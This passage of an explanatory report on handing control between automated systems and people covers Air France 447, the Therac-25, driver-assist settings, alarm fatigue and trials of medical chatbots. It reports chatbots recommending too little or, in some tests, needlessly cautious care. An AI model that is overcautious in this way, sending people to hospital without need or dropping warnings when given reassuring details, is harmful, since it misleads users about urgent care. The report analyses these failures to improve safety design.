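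These rules have applied to new approvals under the amended text since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists amendments up to December 2025, on matters such as data recording and lane changes, but no change to the takeover times. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a further amendment on cars that can use the system in several countries is due for a vote in March 2027.

### Air France 447

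On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes how control returned to the pilots at the moment of failure, without warning and with conflicting information.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet while the captain rested and two co-pilots flew. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, and then so did the system that controls engine thrust. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling, which happens when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

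Ice blocked the aircraft's speed probes for only about a minute. The pilots noticed they had lost reliable speed readings, but neither called for the procedure that covers this. Their displays showed no clear message that the speeds disagreed. One co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data on the wing's angle and silenced the alarm. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the alarm came back. The flight director, a pair of bars that suggest how to steer, also disappeared and returned several times, and sometimes suggested raising the nose.

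About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot announced that he was taking the controls. The co-pilot who had been flying took them back almost immediately without saying so. The sidesticks on this aircraft are not linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

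The pilots had to diagnose the fault, fly by hand and agree on who was flying at the same time. The BEA attributed the accident to a chain of events that also involved training and teamwork, so better messages might not have saved the flight.

### Designing the handover

If the system can predict a problem, it should request a takeover before the person has to act. A car can predict a motorway exit several minutes ahead. The A330 had no comparable warning of the ice, so its designers needed to make the rest of the handover work without advance notice.

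People who take over need to know what they have lost and what they can still use. For the A330, a short message could have read "Airspeed unreliable. Autopilot and stall protection off. Pitch display and engines working." This would have pointed the crew towards the procedure for flying at a known pitch and thrust. If the insulin adviser displays only "Adviser unavailable", the nurse has to find out what is still running and how old the last glucose reading is. A better message would be "Adviser has stopped. Pump still delivering 6 units an hour. Last glucose reading 50 minutes ago. Feed running."

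Adding more signals doesn't always help. In a 2019 study by Yoon and colleagues, drivers watching a video took an average of 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert and 1.88 seconds when it came with vibration. Adding sound to both did not shorten the time further (1.95 seconds).

The machine should also hold a stable state during the transfer if it safely can. Regulation 157 requires the car to keep driving after it signals the driver to take over. On the A330, a designer might consider a mode that briefly holds the last safe pitch and thrust while the crew reads the display. This mode would need its own safety analysis, because turbulence could make those settings wrong, and a fault that disables the autopilot may disable the holding mode too.

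Finally, the handover isn't complete until both sides agree on who has control. In a cockpit, one pilot should announce the change and the other should acknowledge it. The insulin pump could keep its alarm active until the nurse enters a rate herself. Silencing the alarm should not count as taking control, because she may do that before looking at the patient.

### When the person's skill has faded

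Handing control back to a person assumes that they still have the skill to take over, which Bainbridge doubted. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) suggests that skilled doctors may also do worse without AI after using it routinely. The study used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The main measure was the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

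The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing those from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower.

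This was an observational study, so it can't prove that AI caused the fall. The centres assigned examinations to AI or no AI by date, but nobody assigned doctors at random to start using AI, and patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the records don't show. The doctors were also busier in the later period, which had 1,382 colonoscopies (734 of them with AI), 74 per cent more than the earlier one, and tired or hurried doctors may find less. The results also cover only a few months and one country.

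Even if AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp and searched less actively when it was off. Refresher training could restore a lost skill, but correcting a habit may require regular sessions without AI in which the hospital measures how much each doctor finds.

A hospital with the insulin adviser could ask nurses to set some rates without it each month, using the ward's usual method, with a colleague checking them. It should compare the nurses' accuracy with a record from before the adviser was introduced. Without that record, the hospital can't tell whether nurses have become less accurate at setting rates themselves.

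### When a person should not be the fallback

A designer can first check whether a slow but otherwise suitable user would have time to understand the problem and regain control before harm occurs. If not, the machine has to reach a safe state by itself. A driver who is reading in a car travelling at 120 km/h cannot reliably take over to avoid an obstacle 130 metres ahead, but could take over for a motorway exit several minutes away.

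More time to take over doesn't help if the person has only the same faulty information as the machine, such as test results from a contaminated blood sample. People who are asleep, drunk or sedated can't take over, and neither can a robotaxi passenger who doesn't know how to drive. Kahn and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents.

Regulators are now writing rules for cars that may have no driver to take over. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them is not yet final. Countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

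The new rules still give people a role in automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises draft guidance on police officers and others directing traffic, under which some automated functions could pass control to a "fallback user". Manufacturers could also use remote help or let the officer drive. The FIA, the international motoring federation, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that users should not become responsible while the automated system is driving.

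Designers should apply the same test to the insulin adviser at night. If one nurse covers two rooms and may take 20 minutes to reach a patient whose feed has stopped, the hospital needs to know whether his glucose could fall dangerously low in that time. If it could, the pump should reduce the insulin without waiting for her.

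## Designing medical chatbots for people who leave out what matters

Someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain often has no nurse or doctor ready to take over, and she is the chatbot's only source of information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32 per cent of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

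Open conversation is hard to design for because users see no limit on what they can ask. BlueCruise offers hands-free driving only on its mapped roads, but a text box accepts questions about a cold, a child's dose of medicine or a stroke. Users also have to know which facts matter. A doctor asks about recent long flights because they raise the risk of a blood clot in the lung, but a patient with a sore chest may see no reason to mention one. Wrong answers are also hard to spot because they read like right ones. Even doctors often accept wrong advice from AI, and most patients know far less medicine.

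### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people use chatbots to decide what care they need. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios contained irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

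The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the medical conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 answers.

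When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2 per cent.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
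| Model names one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

Participants who used the chatbots did no better than the control group at choosing a level of care. The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The trial did not establish why, but one possibility is that a health service's web page lists the important symptoms, so a reader can recognise one she would not have thought to mention.

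The table shows that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. On average, the models named a relevant condition 26 percentage points less often when participants, rather than the researchers, described the scenario. Participants then named one in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models had in the chat. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of those were right. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 39 per cent were right, so they could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

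Better communication would not have prevented every error, because the models chose the wrong level of care more than four times in ten even when they had the full scenario. The participants were not ill, so the trial can't show how people decide when they are frightened or in pain.

### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could answer. One participant seems to have withheld details on purpose to test whether the chatbot's suggestions were right.

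The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the scenario. In one conversation, a model recommended that a participant in the UK call part of an American phone number and also Australia's emergency number. In the most serious example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got the right advice, to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

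Medical exams do not reveal these problems, because an exam question supplies the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually reached the 60 per cent pass mark for human candidates, and in several cases they scored above 80 per cent on a topic where participants using them scored below 20 per cent.

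The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3 per cent, much better than people did. They were also far too consistent. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores for naming conditions had no relationship to the human scores. A language model playing a patient has the whole scenario in its instructions and doesn't forget a symptom or misread a reply as a person does.

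### Newer models and health products

The Oxford trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models were old by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether that would help real users. Several 2026 tests cover newer systems, but most of them don't include real users.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer product OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. That 52 per cent failure rate comes from only four cases, which covered asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood),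 and the asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 failures. In a further 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, the product missed no emergencies.

The test made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same cases on six general-purpose models to see how much this mattered. With the original format, the models recommended too little urgency in 17 per cent of answers on the four emergency cases. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and allowed an ordinary written reply, the models did so in 50 per cent of answers. The rate fell to 21 per cent when the models had to answer the rewritten messages with a letter.

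Many of the written "misses" advised the patient to seek care that day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood test at home was abnormal. The scoring counted this as care within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed 23 of the written answers, including many difficult ones, rated 20 as safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the reported failure rate depends on the format. But about 60 per cent of all written answers made urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. This works only if the patient does it correctly, and neither test included patients.

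More recent models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded test of respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

Evidence from real conversations also gives designers little reason to rely on model upgrades. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share of health conversations that the researchers rated high-risk rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have brought more serious problems to the later models, so the rise doesn't prove that the models got worse.

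### Results that favour chatbots

A chatbot that interviews the user can diagnose more accurately than one that lets the user lead. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information. The researchers checked whether the chatbot's five suggested diagnoses included the one the user reported getting from a clinician. The versions that asked for more information were on average 27.6 per cent more accurate.

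The chatbot also beat clinicians who read the same conversations, but the clinicians could not ask their own questions. Only 1,228 of the trial's participants reported a diagnosis, and the results do not show whether anyone understood the advice or sought care in time. The researchers work for Google, which makes the chatbot.

People seem willing to answer the questions. In another Google study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with an ordinary chatbot and one that asked for context. They rated the second more helpful and more relevant to their situation, though the chatbots' different screen layouts may have affected the ratings.

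Other tools have a narrower purpose. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two that helped people prepare for an appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the preparation tools as more comprehensive and about as safe, and more users of those tools felt ready for the visit.

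### One headache, two conversations

Suppose a 71-year-old man asks a chatbot, "Headache since this morning and feeling a bit sick. What's the best painkiller?" Three days earlier he slipped on ice and hit his head, and he takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat, so he could be bleeding inside his skull. He mentions neither the fall nor the blood thinner, because the bump soon stopped hurting and he thinks of the tablets as heart medicine.

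In the poor version, the chatbot answers the question he asked. It recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in someone on a blood thinner. It lists tension, dehydration and migraine as common causes, and suggests rest and water. It ends by advising emergency care for a severe headache after a head injury. But he doesn't consider his headache severe or his slip a head injury, so he takes the ibuprofen and goes to bed.

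In the better version, the chatbot postpones the painkiller question and first asks whether the headache came on suddenly and whether he has any weakness, confusion or trouble speaking. He has none of these. The chatbot then asks, "Have you bumped your head in the past few weeks, even lightly?" and "Which medicines do you take every day?"

Once he mentions the slip and the blood thinner, the chatbot stops asking about symptoms and displays, "Go to an emergency department now. Ask someone to take you. Don't take ibuprofen." Underneath, it explains in one sentence that a knock on the head can cause dangerous bleeding in people who take blood thinners.

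The chatbot then asks what he is going to do. He says he will go in the morning if he is no better. It tells him he needs to go tonight and asks what is stopping him. He doesn't want to wake his daughter, so the chatbot offers to connect him to an emergency phone line and gives him a short summary to read out. Doctors would have to check these questions and instructions before anyone used them.

### The evidence for each step

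Asking for missing facts is the best-supported step. The other steps respond to failures researchers have observed, but the trials described above did not test whether these steps prevent them.

| Step | Problem in the poor version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screen for emergencies first | The chatbot discusses painkillers while he may be bleeding. | Plausible |
| Ask for missing facts | He leaves out the fall and the blood thinner. | Trial evidence for better diagnoses and user ratings, but not for safer decisions |
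| Give one clear action | The crucial advice is in the last paragraph. | Plausible |
| Check that he understood | Nobody learns that he plans to go to bed. | Plausible |
| Refer him to a person | He has to arrange care alone. | Trial evidence that chatbots can help people prepare for a visit, but not that they get urgent care sooner |
| Avoid sending everyone to hospital | Not a problem here, but a more cautious chatbot could cause it. | Plausible |

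Emergency screening should not depend entirely on the language model. Ordinary software can ask a short set of fixed questions and stop the conversation when an answer signals danger. Two people with the same symptoms would then get the same instruction, which did not happen in the Oxford trial. The questions need everyday words, since someone who bumped their head may answer no when asked about "head trauma".

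A medical chatbot must not drop a warning because a user adds reassuring details. When Ramaswamy and colleagues described a patient who had thought about taking an overdose, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions. When they added normal laboratory results, it displayed the helpline in none. In borderline physical cases, the product's advice was more likely to change when a relative or friend played down the symptoms. Designers should therefore repeat every emergency test with irrelevant reassuring details added.

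Fixed questions also have to cover how an illness is developing. The asthma patient in Ramaswamy's test had used his inhaler four times without relief, but ChatGPT Health treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. A chatbot can check the course of an illness more directly by asking "Is it getting worse?" and "Did your inhaler help?" than by going through a list of alarming symptoms.

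**Questions about missing facts** can come from a fixed list or from the model. In the Fitbit trial, these approaches were 77.5 and 72.1 per cent accurate, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A fixed list is easier to test, while the model can follow up an unexpected answer. Either way, people may give up before the end. About 40,000 people enrolled in that trial, but only 13,917 completed a conversation. The reasons are unknown, but the low completion rate supports putting the emergency questions first. The chatbot should stop asking once no likely answer would change what the user ought to do.

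**A clear action** says what to do and by when. *CARE-Bench* describes a reply about dizziness that combined self-care advice, conditions for seeking urgent care and a request for more information, which made it hard for an ordinary reader to tell what to do next. If the right action depends on a measurement, the chatbot can ask the user to take it now and report the result. It also needs a safe instruction for a user who can't take the measurement or doesn't reply.

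**Checking understanding** means asking the user to describe her plan, because people usually say yes to "Do you understand?" Her description can reveal a delay, a practical obstacle or a misreading. She may still not carry out the plan, so in an urgent case the chatbot should offer to make the call with her.

**A referral** has to lead to someone who can respond. If the chatbot connects users to a nurse, the provider needs enough nurses for a winter flu outbreak, just as Waymo needed enough remote staff for a power cut. The chatbot also has to tell users what to do if nobody answers. In places with few clinicians, users may be unable to follow advice to "see a doctor tomorrow", so the chatbot should ask what care they can reach.

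### Avoiding needless hospital visits

The easiest way for a chatbot to miss fewer emergencies is to send almost everyone to hospital, but this fills emergency departments with people who don't need them, and users who get the same warning for every headache will learn to ignore it. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 83 of 128 answers about non-urgent cases, though it mostly recommended a routine appointment and never an emergency department.

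The trade-off is easier to judge with numbers. In an invented example, 10,000 people consult a chatbot and 100 of them have an emergency.

| Rule for sending people to hospital | Emergencies caught | Needless hospital visits |
|---|---|---|
| Only obvious danger signs | 90 | 198 |
| Any possible danger sign | 97 | 1,980 |
| Any possible danger sign, confirmed by two more questions | 95 | 396 |

The second rule catches seven more emergencies than the first but causes 1,782 more needless visits, or about 255 for each additional emergency caught. With the extra questions, the chatbot catches five more emergencies than under the first rule and causes 198 more needless visits, or about 40 for each. The questions wrongly dismiss two emergencies, so doctors should examine those cases before choosing the rule.

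Options between staying at home and going to hospital, such as a same-day call from a nurse, also help. In a preliminary run, Fraile Navarro and colleagues instructed models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how urgently the patient needed care. A suspicious mole, for example, may be serious but not need a hospital visit that night. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable advice in 90 per cent of cases, the highest score in their study.

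## Settling conflicts between user preference and safety

Chatbots that ask more questions and cars that repeatedly remind drivers to hold the wheel protect their users but take up their time, and some users will resent this. It is worth looking for changes that improve both safety and convenience before trading one for the other.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) recommends continuously displaying what matters, giving feedback after every action, and letting users act quickly and reverse their actions. These rules make software easier to use and also prevent harm. A nurse who can see the insulin pump's actual rate works faster and is less likely to leave a change unconfirmed. Connecting the feeding pump to the insulin adviser saves her a check and removes one possible cause of a patient's death.

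User preference and safety conflict when a safety check takes time that users want to save, when an alarm that catches nearly every emergency also interrupts people constantly, or when a protection works only if nobody can switch it off.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Only eleven hospitals and clinics had one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed some and seriously injured others. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records.

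The machine treated shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays. An operator set up part of the treatment by hand at the machine, then typed the prescription at a terminal outside the room, and the computer compared the typed entries with the manual setup. Operators complained that the typing took too long. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, explains that AECL changed the software before installing the first unit so that operators could copy the treatment site data by pressing the return key. This saved time but weakened the check, because a comparison catches fewer mistakes when one entry is copied from the other.

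AECL also made it easy to carry on after an error. After faults that AECL considered less serious, the machine paused, and the operator could resume by pressing "P", up to five times before a full reset. Many messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which did not involve patient safety. She understood from her training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

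On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when the patient needed electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other values. The terminal displayed "beam ready". She started the treatment, and the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". The terminal showed 6 units delivered of the 202 she had requested, so she pressed "P" as usual.

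The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when he felt a second. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, about 90 to 140 times the prescribed 180 rads. He died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and one of them reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

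The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error. It appeared only when she edited the prescription quickly, as people do after long practice. One part of the program kept the settings for the mode she had first typed, while another positioned the equipment for the mode she had changed to. Leveson and Turner found no sign of a check that the settings and the equipment matched.

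The older Therac-20 had the same software fault. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, and traced this to the unusual ways they edited the screen. The fault endangered nobody there, because separate hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on. AECL did not duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25, which relied more on software. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

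Leveson and Turner write that some features of the data entry "enhanced usability at the expense of safety", but they call the user interface "really a side issue" in the accidents. Both judgements fit the evidence. Making the operator retype the whole prescription might have delayed her enough to keep the fault from appearing, but her patients' lives would then have depended on her typing slowly. A hardware interlock, which physically prevents a dangerous action, would have let her type quickly without that risk. AECL recalled the machines in 1987 to make extensive changes, including hardware safeguards.

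A better error message, by contrast, would not have required the operators to give anything up. An AECL technician later testified that Malfunction 54 meant a dose that was either too high or too low. The message "Possible overdose: check the patient" would have made clear what to do, provided that such messages were rare enough for the operator to believe them.

### When most alarms are false

How far people can believe an alarm depends on how common the hazard is, as well as on the quality of the detector:

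*share of alarms that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

Here *p* is the share of checks in which a hazard is present, *d* is the share of hazards the system detects, and *f* is the share of harmless checks that set off a false alarm.

Suppose a hospital monitor detects 99 per cent of hazards and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of harmless checks, and that one check in 1,000 involves a hazard. In 100,000 checks, it gives 99 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.9 per cent of its alarms are real. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, as in the ward example, only 9 per cent would be real.

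With the original monitor, the first 20 alarms would all be false for about two nurses in three. Nurses learn from each false alarm that going to the bedside achieves nothing. If they are busy and let an alarm wait, they usually learn that waiting was harmless too. They may start to finish other tasks first, and later silence alarms without looking at the patient. The monitor still detects 99 per cent of hazards in a laboratory test, but it protects patients only if somebody answers their alarms.

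A designer can include this in the comparison between two settings. The answer rates below are invented.

| Setting | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Alarms nurses answer | Hazards they catch, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (99% detection, 5% false) | 99 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 50% | 50 |
| Selective (90% detection, 0.5% false) | 90 | 500 | 15% | 95% | 86 |

The sensitive setting protects more patients than the selective one only if nurses answer more than 86 per cent of its alarms. The calculation assumes that nurses ignore alarms at random, but they may be more likely to answer alarms for the sickest patients. The hospital would need to measure this before choosing a setting. The selective setting misses ten hazards in every 100 no matter how attentive the nurses are, so those patients need another form of protection, such as regular rounds.

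A hospital can sometimes make a detector's alarms more believable by using it only on higher-risk patients. If one in 100 checks on these patients involves a hazard, about one in six alarms at the sensitive setting would be correct. Designers can also move minor faults to a list on the screen and reserve the sound for events that need someone at the bedside. If AECL had done this, "Malfunction 54" would not have looked like the day's other interruptions.

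### BlueCruise's settings

Ford let drivers change several of the protections around its BlueCruise system. The next table shows what the NTSB found about three settings in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E and the two fatal crashes it investigated.

| Setting | What Ford allowed | Role in the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Drivers could switch it off, with BlueCruise still available, until they next started the car. | It was on in both cars but did not brake. |
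| Cruise speed with the speed-limit function on | Up to 20 mph over the posted limit | The function was apparently off in Philadelphia. Investigators could not tell in San Antonio. |
| Top cruise speed in hands-required mode | 113 mph | None |

Ford left some choices to drivers, but they could not switch off the forward collision warning, and the car itself enforced the limits on hands-free mode.

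There is a case for leaving the other settings to drivers. The NTSB acknowledges that the 20 mph tolerance lets drivers accept responsibility for their own speed, and Kahn and colleagues point out that American authorities usually hold the driver responsible for a crash. The car may also brake for no reason, or misread a speed limit and slow down sharply on a fast road. And a driver who dislikes a strict limit can switch BlueCruise off and drive just as fast.

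The NTSB responds that drivers can take responsibility for a risk only if they can judge it. They would have to know the limits of automatic braking and allow for them when choosing a speed. The board calls relying on drivers to do this "not an effective safety strategy". It also objects to letting drivers remove a layer of protection while partial automation is on, because they may be paying less attention then.

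The physics of braking supports the NTSB on speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car travelling at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone needs about 2.1 times the braking distance of one at the limit. A car at 113 mph needs about 3.3 times the distance it would need at 62 mph, the highest speed at which the coming US standard requires cars to avoid a stopped vehicle. The NTSB calls 113 mph "clearly excessive" and points out that the tolerance undermines the speed-limit function. Even with that function on, the Philadelphia driver could have cruised through the roadworks at 65 mph, only about 7 mph slower than she did.

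The evidence for locking automatic braking on is weaker, since neither driver had switched it off. But a lock that applied only while BlueCruise was on would take little away from drivers. In April, NTSB (2026) asked Ford to require automatic braking during BlueCruise in new vehicles, and to set speed tolerances that suit the system's abilities, the traffic and the road. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum operating speeds for partial automation.

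### Who has the last word

Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should be able to override a protection. Kahn and colleagues compare the two largest, Airbus and Boeing. Airbus builds "hard" limits into its flight controls, which stop pilots from exceeding the speeds and movements the aircraft can safely handle. Boeing uses "soft" limits, which warn pilots but let them continue. A pilot might have a good reason to exceed a limit, such as avoiding a collision with another aircraft.

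Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, so their records don't show that either approach is better. The accidents show how each can fail. Airbus's hard limits depend on sensors, and Air France 447 lost its stall protection when the airspeed readings failed. After the accident, critics worried that pilots had come to depend on such protections and were losing their skills. Boeing departed from its approach with MCAS, which repeatedly worked against the pilots. They could override it, but Boeing had not told them enough about it, which Kahn and colleagues think may have violated the company's principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience. They conclude that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots.

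Two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, allow a closer comparison because they do much the same things. Both track aircraft and missiles, and both can fire without human approval unless someone stops them. The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default because a crew has very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. The Navy gave people a larger role, and several trained sailors help identify a target even when Aegis is in an automatic mode.

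During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. The default mode can't fully explain the incidents, because in some, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack. Kahn and colleagues attribute this partly to training, which relied on rote drills and taught crews to react quickly and trust the system.

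The Navy's approach failed in the opposite way. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had been warned of a possible attack.

A few disasters in very different circumstances can't show which service's policy leads to fewer deaths. But the Patriot cases show that a confirmation button adds little protection if the person pressing it lacks the time or independent information to judge the target. The Vincennes case shows that people with final authority can also overrule a machine that is right. Before giving that authority to either the person or the machine, designers need to ask which will have better information at that moment.

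### Can high automation and high control coexist?

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank ranked systems on a ten-level scale, from a person making every decision to the computer acting and ignoring the person. On this scale, every step towards automation takes some control away from the user. Shneiderman instead puts automation and human control on separate scales, and argues that a well-designed system can often score highly on both. A phone camera, for example, adjusts focus and exposure by itself, but the user sees a preview and can touch the screen to focus on something else.

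Shneiderman allows exceptions for airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons, which may have to act before anyone could intervene. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of automated trading, where traders' authority becomes meaningless if the market collapses before they can react. Shneiderman also warns against too much human control, which lets people make deadly mistakes, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) likewise treats over-automation and over-control as separate dangers. He recommends interlocks to prevent such mistakes. For instance, pilots can use reverse thrust only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

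One of his examples is a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers. The patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose, but the pump makes the patient wait 6 to 10 minutes between doses and limits the total over one to four hours. In his most advanced version, software also chooses a suitable dose for each patient, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

Suppose, for illustration, that each squeeze of the trigger delivers one unit, the lockout is 10 minutes, and the limit is 16 units in any four hours. A patient who squeezes at every opportunity reaches the limit after two and a half hours. Until then, she controls when each dose comes. For the next hour and a half, the pump gives her nothing, however much pain she is in, unless a nurse intervenes.

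Shneiderman's claim holds for the pump as a whole because the patient and the machine control different decisions. It doesn't settle whether the patient's request or the machine's limit should prevail when they conflict over a particular dose. The designer still has to decide that, and should give the patient a quick way to reach a nurse when the limit leaves her in pain.

Having control also does little good if the person isn't paying attention, as the San Antonio crash showed. Shneiderman acknowledges that keeping people vigilant and skilled remains difficult. He argues from examples rather than an experiment, and says that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Without such measures, it is easy to classify a failure after the fact. For example, he lists the Patriot shootdowns as a disaster of excessive autonomy, although a person had confirmed some of the attacks.

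### Choosing what to lock

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks the ways to reduce risk. Manufacturers should first make the design itself safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on safety information and training, with each step leaving more for the user to do.

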